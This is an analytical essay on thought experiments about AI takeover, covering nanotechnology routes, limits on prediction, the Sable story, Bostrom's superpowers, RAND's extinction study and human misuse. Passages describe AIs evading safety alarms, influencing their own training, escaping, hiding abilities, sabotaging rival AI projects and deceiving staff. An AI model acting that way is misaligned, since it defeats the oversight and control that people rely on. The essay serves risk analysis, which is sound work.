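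### The nanotechnology route

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and about 19,000 years' thinking in a week. A common objection is that it would still have to wait for human hands to do anything. Yudkowsky answers that it would put all its ingenuity into finding a faster way to act.

In his story, the AI learns to design proteins, has a laboratory make some, and finds a person to do the remaining manual work. The proteins form crude machines, which build better ones, until the AI has tiny machines that can copy themselves. He guessed that this might take a week. The AI's goal at this stage is "rapid infrastructure", his term for a way of changing the world on a large scale at something like the speed of the AI's thought. Molecular machines suit this because very small parts can move very quickly and their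 raw material is everywhere.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the details as a forecast, and thought that a cleverer mind might find a better way. In the same chapter he considered an AI only as clever as a human genius. He thought that one such AI would not be much more dangerous than a hostile human genius, but that many of them could fight humanity as one nation fights another. He doubted that AI would stop at that level.

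In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called a newer version of the nanotechnology story his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, meaning that a real AI would do at least this well. If the nanomachines can't work, the story sets no minimum, and the claim that such an AI would kill everyone has to rest on other methods.

In this version, the machines kill everyone at the same moment, before anybody can fight back, and make the AI independent of human industry. Without them, the AI needs other ways to overpower people and avoid a long struggle, and somebody or something to keep its computers running afterwards.

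### What happened when researchers tried

Yudkowsky called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". "Diamondoid" refers to stiff, cage-like carbon structures similar to diamond. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, reviewed the research behind the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

The main project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, began in the early 2000s and followed the ideas of Eric Drexler, who first championed molecular nanotechnology. Its leaders planned to start by placing a few atoms, then assemble complicated structures, then do this on a large scale. They hoped to achieve large-scale assembly by 2023 and to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

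One of their papers simulated the most basic step, putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool made of a few atoms has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break it. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away, which may well pull the brick off too. In the simulation, one tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time, and the tools would have stuck to each other if they met. In a later, more detailed simulation, the better tool always succeeded, which titotal finds hard to believe.

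Only Philip Moriarty's team did experiments for the project. Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had begun as a critic of the idea. The team worked on diamond for ten months but abandoned it because individual atoms on a diamond surface are so hard to see that the team couldn't have checked whether an attempt had worked. It then moved to silicon and made a microscopic switch that a probe could flip. titotal found very little research on the topic after 2013, and guesses that at the present rate nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if anyone can build them at all. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, similarly wrote that manufacturing with atomic precision doesn't exist and may not be feasible, but could have dramatic effects if it is.

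This is good evidence about one difficult material and a small, underfunded group of people, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. One of titotal's readers complained that the review mostly ignored such an AI, and titotal does limit the analysis to roughly the next decade and assumes that AI doesn't rapidly improve itself.

The chemical objections to diamond machines also suggest biology as an alternative. According to *Grey goo is unlikely*, controlling a reaction atom by atom requires something very much like an enzyme, and living cells are already full of enzymes. titotal considers machines made from DNA the most promising area of the field. Another reader remarked that engineered bacteria could kill people without diamond machines. Ruling out diamond machines therefore leaves biological routes open, and an author who forbids "new technology" has to specify whether that includes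 new organisms.

titotal's readers also argued about how much it matters if a favourite example fails. One imagined a woman who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could be right, but her listeners should trust her warning a little less than before. Another reader replied that the real fear had always been sabotage, and that the boilers were only one way of doing it. But if somebody offered the ten clearest ways to sabotage the ship and none of them would work, everyone should worry less, so the failure of one should count for something.

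### Whether an AI could skip the experiments

An AI that learns the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, because a computer can apply the rules exactly. Physicists know the rules of chemistry too, but they can't calculate the results exactly. For example, one unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If each electron's position has three coordinates and each coordinate can take ten values, a full description needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

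Scientists use approximations instead, then test in the laboratory whether they were good enough. titotal points out that an accurate simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* concludes that nobody could create these machines today without focused physical research and help from top human-run laboratories.

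Yudkowsky expects a cleverer mind to need less evidence. According to *AGI Ruin*, one bit of new information (the answer to a yes-or-no question) can rule out at most half of the possibilities. If one of a million equally likely designs works, an ideal researcher could find it with 20 yes-or-no results, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. At a week per result, that would take about five months. Testing the designs one by one at the same pace would take about 10,000 years on average.

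Real experiments rarely split the possibilities so neatly, and the working design may not be among the million. But the example shows why both sides can be confident, because the critics are thinking about how many experiments people need and Yudkowsky about how few a perfect reasoner would need. Nobody knows where a superintelligence would fall between the two.

Running experiments side by side also saves time. A thousand experiments that take a week each would take about 19 years in sequence, but ten weeks if a laboratory could run a hundred at once. This works only when the experiments don't depend on each other's results. It also requires more equipment and staff, and the staff may ask what the work is for.

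Yudkowsky has been right about one of the steps, predicting how proteins fold. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could do this, and he notes that he hears the question less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to do it. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from a huge collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a similar collection for molecular machines because the machines don't exist.

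If the critics are right about the experiments, people gain time. An AI that needs years of laboratory work has to hide its purpose from the staff that whole time, while its owners can study it.

### What even a superintelligence couldn't predict

An AI that can't invent new tools might still plan much further ahead than people. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that such planning has firm limits. They imagine a mind with unlimited computing power and look for things it couldn't predict, since no weaker mind could predict them either. This is also an a fortiori argument, but its conclusion is reassuring.

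The limits come from chaos, which in mathematics means that small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the season's usual weather. More accurate measurements help little. AI Impacts, the project that published the essay, calculated that in pinball the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If you know the position to within a tenth of a millimetre, you lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. Knowing it a million times more accurately, to within the width of an atom, lets you follow the ball for only eight or nine more bounces.

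Heninger and Johnson think some important parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason. If so, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a person precisely for a long time. It might still persuade a gatekeeper once, which takes much less foresight.

A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation leaves out the player, so it can't show a limit on anyone's skill. A good player doesn't need to predict 20 bounces, because they can catch the ball with a flipper and aim again. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would apply equally to people, who still carry out plans in an unpredictable world. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, someone would have to show that people have already found almost everything predictable in the world. The essay also notes that chaotic systems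 can sometimes be controlled from outside. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings unpredictably, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright.

A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* agreed that an AI could steer a chaotic system, but only for as long as it could keep intervening. This limit counts against Yudkowsky's 2022 story more than against slower ones, because the machines in his story spread around the world and strike on a timer, so they have to work the first time. An AI that is secretly running a company can see that a plan is failing and try something else.

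### Duller means, and the day after

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to the nanotechnology story in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He argues that weaker AIs will come before any AI that can defeat humanity with nanotechnology. He expects that by the time such an AI exists, the weaker ones will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

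The second possibility might be good news, since people would then have much better tools of their own when they faced the nanotechnology, but the first is not reassuring. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like a sudden coup, and that a world in which AI only does research could be less than a year away from one with "killer robots everywhere". In such a world the AI wouldn't have to invent an army or build one secretly, because people would already have built one for their own reasons. Lee's objection that somebody would notice the factories therefore wouldn't apply.

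Christiano's more ordinary means can replace nanotechnology as a weapon, but not as a source of electricity and spare parts. A war or pandemic that killed nearly everyone would also leave power stations without operators. An AI that wanted to survive would need a substitute for human industry before it got rid of people, and in *AGI Ruin* nanotechnology is that substitute. Lee and Cotra's disagreement about how long AI will depend on people therefore matters much more if the AI can't use nanotechnology.

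The AI could avoid this problem by taking control and keeping people working, or by waiting until people seeking profit had automated enough of the economy.

A more extreme suggestion is that the AI could rebuild industry from what people left behind. In this scenario, everyone is dead, and a single AI of human ability runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and has two robots. It collects more chips and panels from empty buildings, each chip runs another copy, and the robots build more robots from scavenged parts. Eventually the copies make their own chips, perhaps by a slow and simple method that is too expensive for any company to use.

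Whether a robot population can sustain itself depends on how long each robot lasts and how quickly it can help build others. A robot that lasts two years and adds one robot a year leaves two successors, so the population grows. If it lasts only six months, it leaves half a successor on average, and the population dies out. Scavenged parts help only until they run out. Humans build and repair today's robots, so an AI that killed everyone now would put its own survival at enormous risk.

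Without nanotechnology, an AI that wants to survive has to take control well before it can do without people. Until it can, which could take years, the people running the mines and power stations could refuse to work, sabotage the machines or bargain.

### Sable, a partly restricted story

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story that does not rely on early nanotechnology. A company called Galvanic gives a new AI, Sable, a set of hard mathematics problems. Sable gets past Galvanic's safety measures, influences its own later training and escapes. Copies of it break into Galvanic and replace a smaller commercial version with one that suits Sable. Sable later builds a specialised version of itself for biomedicine, and the world suffers a pandemic in several waves.

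*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the two authors wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have easily become superintelligent, and the plot would have jumped from the start of the seventh chapter to the ninth. They think history often moves in jumps like that, as when people woke up in August 1945 to news of the atomic bomb, but they expected readers to find a faster story less plausible.

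Withholding new technology from Sable makes the story more useful as a thought experiment, because readers can examine the steps one at a time. It also gives the humans more chances to stop Sable, so more of their failures to do so need explaining.

Sable still has abilities beyond those of 2025's AI. It thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 chips, mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. If each list counted as one word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much. The story also requires new biology, and Sable becomes superintelligent in the ninth chapter, so the restrictions don't last until the end.

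A 40-minute video by the YouTube channel AI in Context retells the story with fewer of these assumptions. The channel lists the changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| | Sable in the book | Sable in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Remembers what it learns over the long term | No special long-term memory |
| Use of many chips | One mind that improves as it runs on more machines | Many separate copies |
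| Reasoning | Mostly lists of numbers | Words and word fragments |
| Changing itself | Thinks in ways that steer how Galvanic's training changes it | Retrains itself directly |

AI in Context made some of these changes to keep the video short and others to make Sable more like current AI. The channel concludes that a risky scenario may not need a major breakthrough in how AI works, and that more capable versions of existing systems might be enough.

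Using a weaker AI would strengthen the argument, provided each step still works. Some steps become harder. In the book, one of Galvanic's alarms fails because Sable's thoughts have turned into something like a different language. People can read words much more easily, so an AI that reasons in words needs some other way to avoid detection. Separate copies also have to coordinate, which a single mind doesn't have to do.

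### What AI discovered in 2026

In one scene of the book, which the video leaves out, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but decides not to because the proof would attract attention. In November 2026, people proved the hypothesis with the help of AI.

Christiano predicted something like this. He argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which works against any AI that hides its abilities. By the time an AI can develop nanotechnology, people should already have seen AIs do nearly as impressive things. The proof fits his prediction, but a model that shows its mathematical ability could still hide some other ability.

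The proof also shows that one common restriction is out of date. In the 2014 story about CATE, the AI knew no science beyond obvious extensions of current theories. AI in mathematics is no longer limited in this way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The three withdrawn preprints contained a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%.

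Later that month, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the task is to find out whether one set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs exponentially more work as the number of choices grows, so that adding some fixed number of choices always doubles the work. OpenAI's AI refuted this with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that one of the company's models found the core of a method that avoids this exponential growth on 16 October, with no human input. The result concerns how the work grows as puzzles get ever larger,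 so it doesn't by itself make any puzzle of practical size easier.

The objection that discovery needs slow experiments does not apply to mathematics, which requires no laboratory. When a computer can check a proof, an AI can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail, much as it does in Go.

For takeover stories, this matters most in cryptography, because encryption relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on 5 December 2026. The two companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

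For a bank's purposes, a new way to break encryption is new technology, and an AI could find one by thinking. A thought experiment that excludes nanotechnology but not new mathematics may therefore leave the AI a much easier route into other people's computers than AIs have in earlier stories.

Laboratory science has changed less abruptly. AI predicts the structures of proteins, designs new ones, suggests drugs and materials, and plans experiments, which robots carry out in some laboratories. This makes each round of experiments more productive. But cells still take time to grow, and doctors who test a drug still have to wait to see how patients respond. A writer who sets a story in 2026 can reasonably assume that an AI can't produce a new physical technology in a week, but no longer that it can't discover anything new.

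## An AI with only a few strong abilities, or no aims of its own

CATE, Karnofsky's copies and Sable are all competent at a wide range of tasks. A stricter thought experiment leaves an AI with one or two strong abilities and makes it ordinary at everything else. Whether it could still cause a catastrophe depends on which abilities it keeps and whether it can use them to gain others.

### Six superpowers

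Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The middle column of the table follows *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on these superpowers. The last column shows how an AI might use each ability to gain others and draws partly on suggestions from the guide's readers.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for | How it could lead to other abilities |
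|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Building the skills it lacks |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Only through people who follow its plans |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Getting AI researchers to improve it |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computers, escaping control | Paying for help with stolen money |
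| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Selling inventions and spending the proceeds |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Hiring people to build what it lacks |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilisation. The AI models that beat champion debaters in 2026 fall far short of this, because the rest of civilisation includes every other speaker, newspaper and advertising agency. It also includes other AIs, so if two rival AIs are equally good at hacking, neither has the hacking superpower.

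### Which abilities lead to others

Intelligence amplification is the most flexible of the six superpowers. An AI that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills, and Bostrom writes that all other intellectual abilities are then within its "indirect reach". In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader thought this superpower much more important than the rest. Another replied that other superpowers might be enough. An AI that is extraordinarily good at manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money and ordinary social skills could probably hire them, and it could get the money from hacking or business.

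Strategy is harder to convert. The same reader couldn't say what superhuman strategy would be, apart from great skill in particular fields. A brilliant plan for a bank robbery is little use to someone who has no accomplices and can't open a safe.

All these conversions assume that the AI is at least ordinary at everything else. Making an AI weak at everything else is a very different restriction from making it incapable of everything else. A chess program, for example, is far better than any person at chess, but it can't enter a tournament for the prize money or spend the winnings on AI research.

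Bostrom's high standard also makes superpowers difficult to buy. An AI could hire good hackers, but it would have to hire most of them to surpass the rest of civilisation at hacking. It could pay for research into something better, but that takes time. Another reader pointed out that an AI that redesigns itself may have to relearn what it knew, and that a competing project could overtake it in the meantime.

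Bostrom also concludes that an AI with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe without being very capable. Human-level intelligence, or strength in only a few narrow areas, would be enough if the AI were sufficiently patient and careful about threats to its survival. An AI would therefore need superpowers mainly to get past people and rival AIs.

### Whether more intelligence brings more power

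The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over the physical world. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the relation between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't control what happens to mice.

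One reader replied that both kinds of AI could exist, and that the arrival of elephants might mean that humans were coming soon. Others disagreed about what had made humans powerful. One argued that people 20,000 years ago could do little more than chimpanzees, and that the rest of humans' power came from language, writing and accumulated knowledge. Another objected that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

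The guide raises the possibility that the decisive change for humans was a better ability to pass on knowledge, rather than better general intelligence. If so, Davis is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but one ability of the right kind can. This isn't reassuring, since AI models can learn from much of what people have written. But humans are the only species to have made this leap, and one case is weak evidence of how much power an AI would gain.

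### A lower threshold for disaster

Bostrom's scenario requires a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the AI dominate the world completely. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) adds a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough superiority "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths, or about one person in 800. An AI that caused such a catastrophe and destroyed itself in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

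Sotala also drops the requirement of superintelligence. People worry about a superintelligence because they assume it has whatever abilities a takeover requires, but an AI with only those abilities would be dangerous too. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Sotala argues that an AI only has to be strong in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for a takeover, in reply to some critics who dismiss superintelligence because an AI might not exceed people in every dimension.

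How strong an ability has to be to pose a danger depends on the world's defences. Hacking skills that could shut down hospitals today might achieve little after engineers repaired the flaws they exploit. Sotala also points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. That person's power comes from access to the weapons, so what people connect an AI to may matter more than how clever it is.

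The lower threshold also changes when an AI might act. A single AI that expects to become overwhelmingly powerful has good reason to wait, but waiting may be worse if it has rivals. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 30% chance next year, but a rival has a 90% chance of acting first and ruining its plans. Waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so it does better to act now. Sotala imagines several desperate AIs reasoning like this and doing catastrophic damage before people contain them.

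Showing that an AI could gain a major strategic advantage is therefore easier than showing that it could take over, but it proves less, because people could recover from the desperate AIs' attacks and tighten their controls. Sotala warns that recovery isn't certain, because a catastrophe could disrupt institutions so badly that another AI project goes wrong and does even more harm.

An AI that is good only at strategy needs others to carry out its plans. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google does so by following an AI's advice on product launches and company strategy, and grows too powerful for society to stop. More generally, Sotala notes that an AI could officially only give advice but in practice be in charge, because it had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by disagreeing. Besides strategy, though, the AI in the Google scenario needs considerable skill at programming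 and deception, because it also writes code that secretly sabotages other people's AI projects.

### An AI that only trades

Trading is a good test of a single strong ability because money can buy many others. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that outperformed everyone else on the stock market and made trillions of dollars, compared with the billions that hedge funds (private investment firms) make. Its owners could use the money to develop more general and more powerful AI. Even if the AI never learned to do anything but trade, it could disrupt the economy by acquiring a large part of the world's assets.

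Another reader replied that people would shut the stock markets permanently before they let one trader dominate them. Anyone who wanted shares, the reader said, would then have to come to the trading floor and sign for them on paper. Somebody else thought a trading system could make billions, but would have to buy and run companies to get much further.

People would probably have time to react to an AI that could only trade. If it started with $1 billion and doubled its money every year, it would need about ten years to reach $1 trillion. Well before then, investors who kept losing to it would become reluctant to trade with it, and its huge orders would push prices against it. Authorities could also ban the firm or limit what it may own, which would be much less disruptive than closing the markets. The AI couldn't open accounts under false names, lobby against the ban or move its money abroad.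 If it could, the authorities might see a thousand moderately successful investors and have no reason to intervene, but the AI would then have more than one ability.

The AI could do harm more quickly by causing a financial crash. But a crash would kill ten million people only if it led to something else, such as a breakdown in the food trade, and the AI wouldn't control those later steps. One reader found an AI that ran a shipping company more worrying, because it would know how to act on the physical world. The trading AI's profits would also belong to its owners, so much of the danger depends on how they spend them.

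### Working backwards from extinction

Researchers can also begin with a harm and work out which abilities it would require. A team at RAND did this for human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer, a member of the team, explained in Scientific American that they hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would refute this. The team investigated only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

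They examined three threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on each:

- **Nuclear war.** A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. But even if every one of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, the team expected some people to survive, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this means.
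- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but couldn't rule it out.
- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** The team thought that people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. Some industrial gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, however, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

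The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Bostrom's list has no equivalent of the last item. An AI could have all six superpowers and still stop working when the power stations failed, unless it had first used those powers to build a replacement for human workers.

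An AI that left most people alive wouldn't have to maintain itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a different list of abilities for loss of control. AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which judged current systems incapable of causing loss of control. But the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 had already shown some ability to gain access, and their owners took weeks or months to notice.

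Control over physical systems may also become easier to get. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In the same paper, RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods, and argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

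This is a reasonable objection to treating extinction as a single attack. But German troops had already invaded the country by then, and the Observatory doesn't explain in any detail how an AI would get a comparable army. It suggests that an AI could manipulate the media, or steal money and hire people. One commenter asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, and thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and had never claimed that a nuclear war would be tolerable.

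The RAND team also recognised that its method of studying each threat separately can make extinction look harder to cause than it would be. A capable attacker might combine threats, so that people who survived a disease died in a war. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### When a person supplies the aim

The RAND report says extinction isn't plausible unless "an actor" intentionally seeks it. That actor could be a person, in which case an AI without aims of its own could meet the other requirements or help the person meet them.

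The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of dangerous AI combines three properties: advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what power over people would make possible. A person can supply the last two to an AI that has only the first. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. If that AI were superb at engineering and hacking but never planned anything, a factory owner who wanted power could choose each step, have the AI carry it out and keep inspectors away. The result could be just as bad for everyone else.

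People have already used software with no aims of its own to do deliberate damage. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but its makers chose the target and planned the attack.

A sceptic could answer that the owner and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the scenario has only moved the aim from the AI to its owner. That is true, but having a human owner behind the danger changes what people can do about it. The owner may need accomplices and leave messages and payments that investigators can trace. One person can also direct only so many AIs at once. But an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants offers no protection against an owner who wants to do harm.

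In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give people, whether or not it ever disobeyed them. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientists and engineers. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and developed chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but fell far short of their goal. A superintelligent adviser might have given them the competence they lacked.

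The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which in Nielsen's version holds that some cheap, easily made technology could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen accepts that human scientists might eventually discover one without AI, but he worries that a superintelligence could find it much sooner and make it available to people with little expertise.

Developers can train AI to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts this will be enough, because armies and some other groups will want systems without such limits. He also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful with dangerous biology.

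Nielsen thinks the best reply is a different one, that police, intelligence agencies and controls on laboratory equipment could stop attackers even if they had an AI's help, and that the defenders would have AI too. He expects this to work for a while, but worries that institutions could fail to keep up with a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake shows that experts can be badly wrong about a new weapon, but it isn't evidence that a cheap technology capable of ending humanity exists.

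Nielsen removes the AI's aims but leaves it superhuman at nearly everything, so his argument is little help in judging how dangerous a weaker AI without aims would be.

### When nobody wants a catastrophe

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools* (2020) describes a slower kind of harm. Political campaigns, companies and ideological movements could use AI to find the most convincing message for each audience, or to choose what people read. Such tools would need no aims of their own, and their users might only want to win an election or sell a product. Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve gradually and defences to improve as well. But he thought even a moderate decline in people's ability to reason together would make society worse at solving its problems, including those AI creates, and could increase the risk of war.

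Later experiments partly support this. AI persuaded people better than expert humans did, although most of the effect wore off within months. The experiments don't show that public reasoning has become worse. Even if it had, a catastrophe would still require people to do something like start a war or ignore a warning.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. An AI that lacks both can still pursue an aim. For example, an AI that tries to reduce a hospital's costs might turn away the sickest patients without any ill will. They treat such misalignment as one of four kinds of pathway to catastrophe. The other three are harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe use of AI. All three could occur with an AI that has no aims.

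AI could lead to extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future. Disempowerment could happen without a sudden disaster. A government might let AI draft its budgets because the drafts are good, then stop training officials to write them, and eventually have nobody who could judge whether a budget made sense. If this happened throughout society and people had no realistic way to reverse it, they would have lost control without any AI trying to take it.

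Handing over work doesn't by itself lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to overrule an AI, the means to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence and don't estimate how likely any of the outcomes is.

They describe the common problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

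*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the capabilities of AI at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens when the first grows faster than the second. The two have no common unit, so the formula is shorthand and can't produce a measurement. A constant gap may already be unsafe, and a widening one needn't be dangerous if people began with a large margin of safety.

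Competition can lead companies to drop human checks on AI even when everyone sees the problem. Suppose one bank has a person check every loan decision, while its rival lets an AI answer in a second. The careful bank loses customers until it drops the check too. The banks might prefer that they both keep checks, but either would lose customers by keeping them alone. An AI without aims wouldn't resist if the banks restored the checks, but they would still need an agreement or a regulator to make them do so together.

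## When the scenario finds a way to cause harm: is it evidence?

CATE got rich without a body, and in Karnofsky's scenario, copies of a human-level AI outnumbered armies though none of them was a genius. If those routes to harm would work, an AI needs neither a body nor genius to cause the harm in question. Critics doubt that many such routes would work, and some doubt that even one that would work is much evidence about real AI.

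### Abilities the author doesn't mention

An author who takes one ability away from an AI may rely on another without saying so. For example, an AI that can't hypnotise anyone may still direct thousands of hired people. That is a rare skill, which human managers learn over years of dealing with colleagues and many clever people never learn. Authors often just define the AI as generally competent and don't explain where it learned to manage people.

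Stories in which an AI develops a weapon often have a similar gap. They assume that more thinking makes research much faster, but the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without an obvious matching acceleration in science. Manufacturing also takes time. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Governments had reasons to go slowly that an AI wouldn't share, such as budget disputes and pilot safety. But if an AI arms itself in a few months, the author should still explain how it speeds up factories and suppliers.

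Readers of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* made this complaint in 2014. One wanted a couple of pages on technology and motives, and called anything less "an underpants gnomes kind of a story". In the cartoon South Park, gnomes steal underpants to make a profit, but none of them knows the step in between.

One of the suggested routes has a gap of this kind. An AI breaks into one computer after another until it controls nearly all of them, then uses them to think, suppress news about itself and run factory robots. For this, the AI would need to be able to run factories, not just damage them. Another reader brought up the Stuxnet worm, which reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its makers still couldn't have used Iran's nuclear programme remotely to build bombs and rockets for themselves.

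One defender of the request argued that many people can't picture a takeover at all, so even a rough example would help them, and more rigorous versions could follow. A critic called this material for a "Dark Arts exercise", meaning unfair persuasion. Another defender pointed out that governments also ask experts to imagine disasters. The critic replied that the government exercises begin with a long list of conditions.

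The critics are right that a story written to help people picture something isn't evidence that it could happen. But if the story relies on an unstated premise, the author can state it. Once the story says that the AI can manage a large staff, readers can check how well existing AI does this. This doesn't solve the problem only when the missing premise is the ability the author meant to remove, as happened with CATE's escape.

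### Details that make a story convincing

Filling the gaps creates another problem, because each added step makes the whole story less likely but can make it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper. They described an outspoken woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and was deeply concerned about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But the second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

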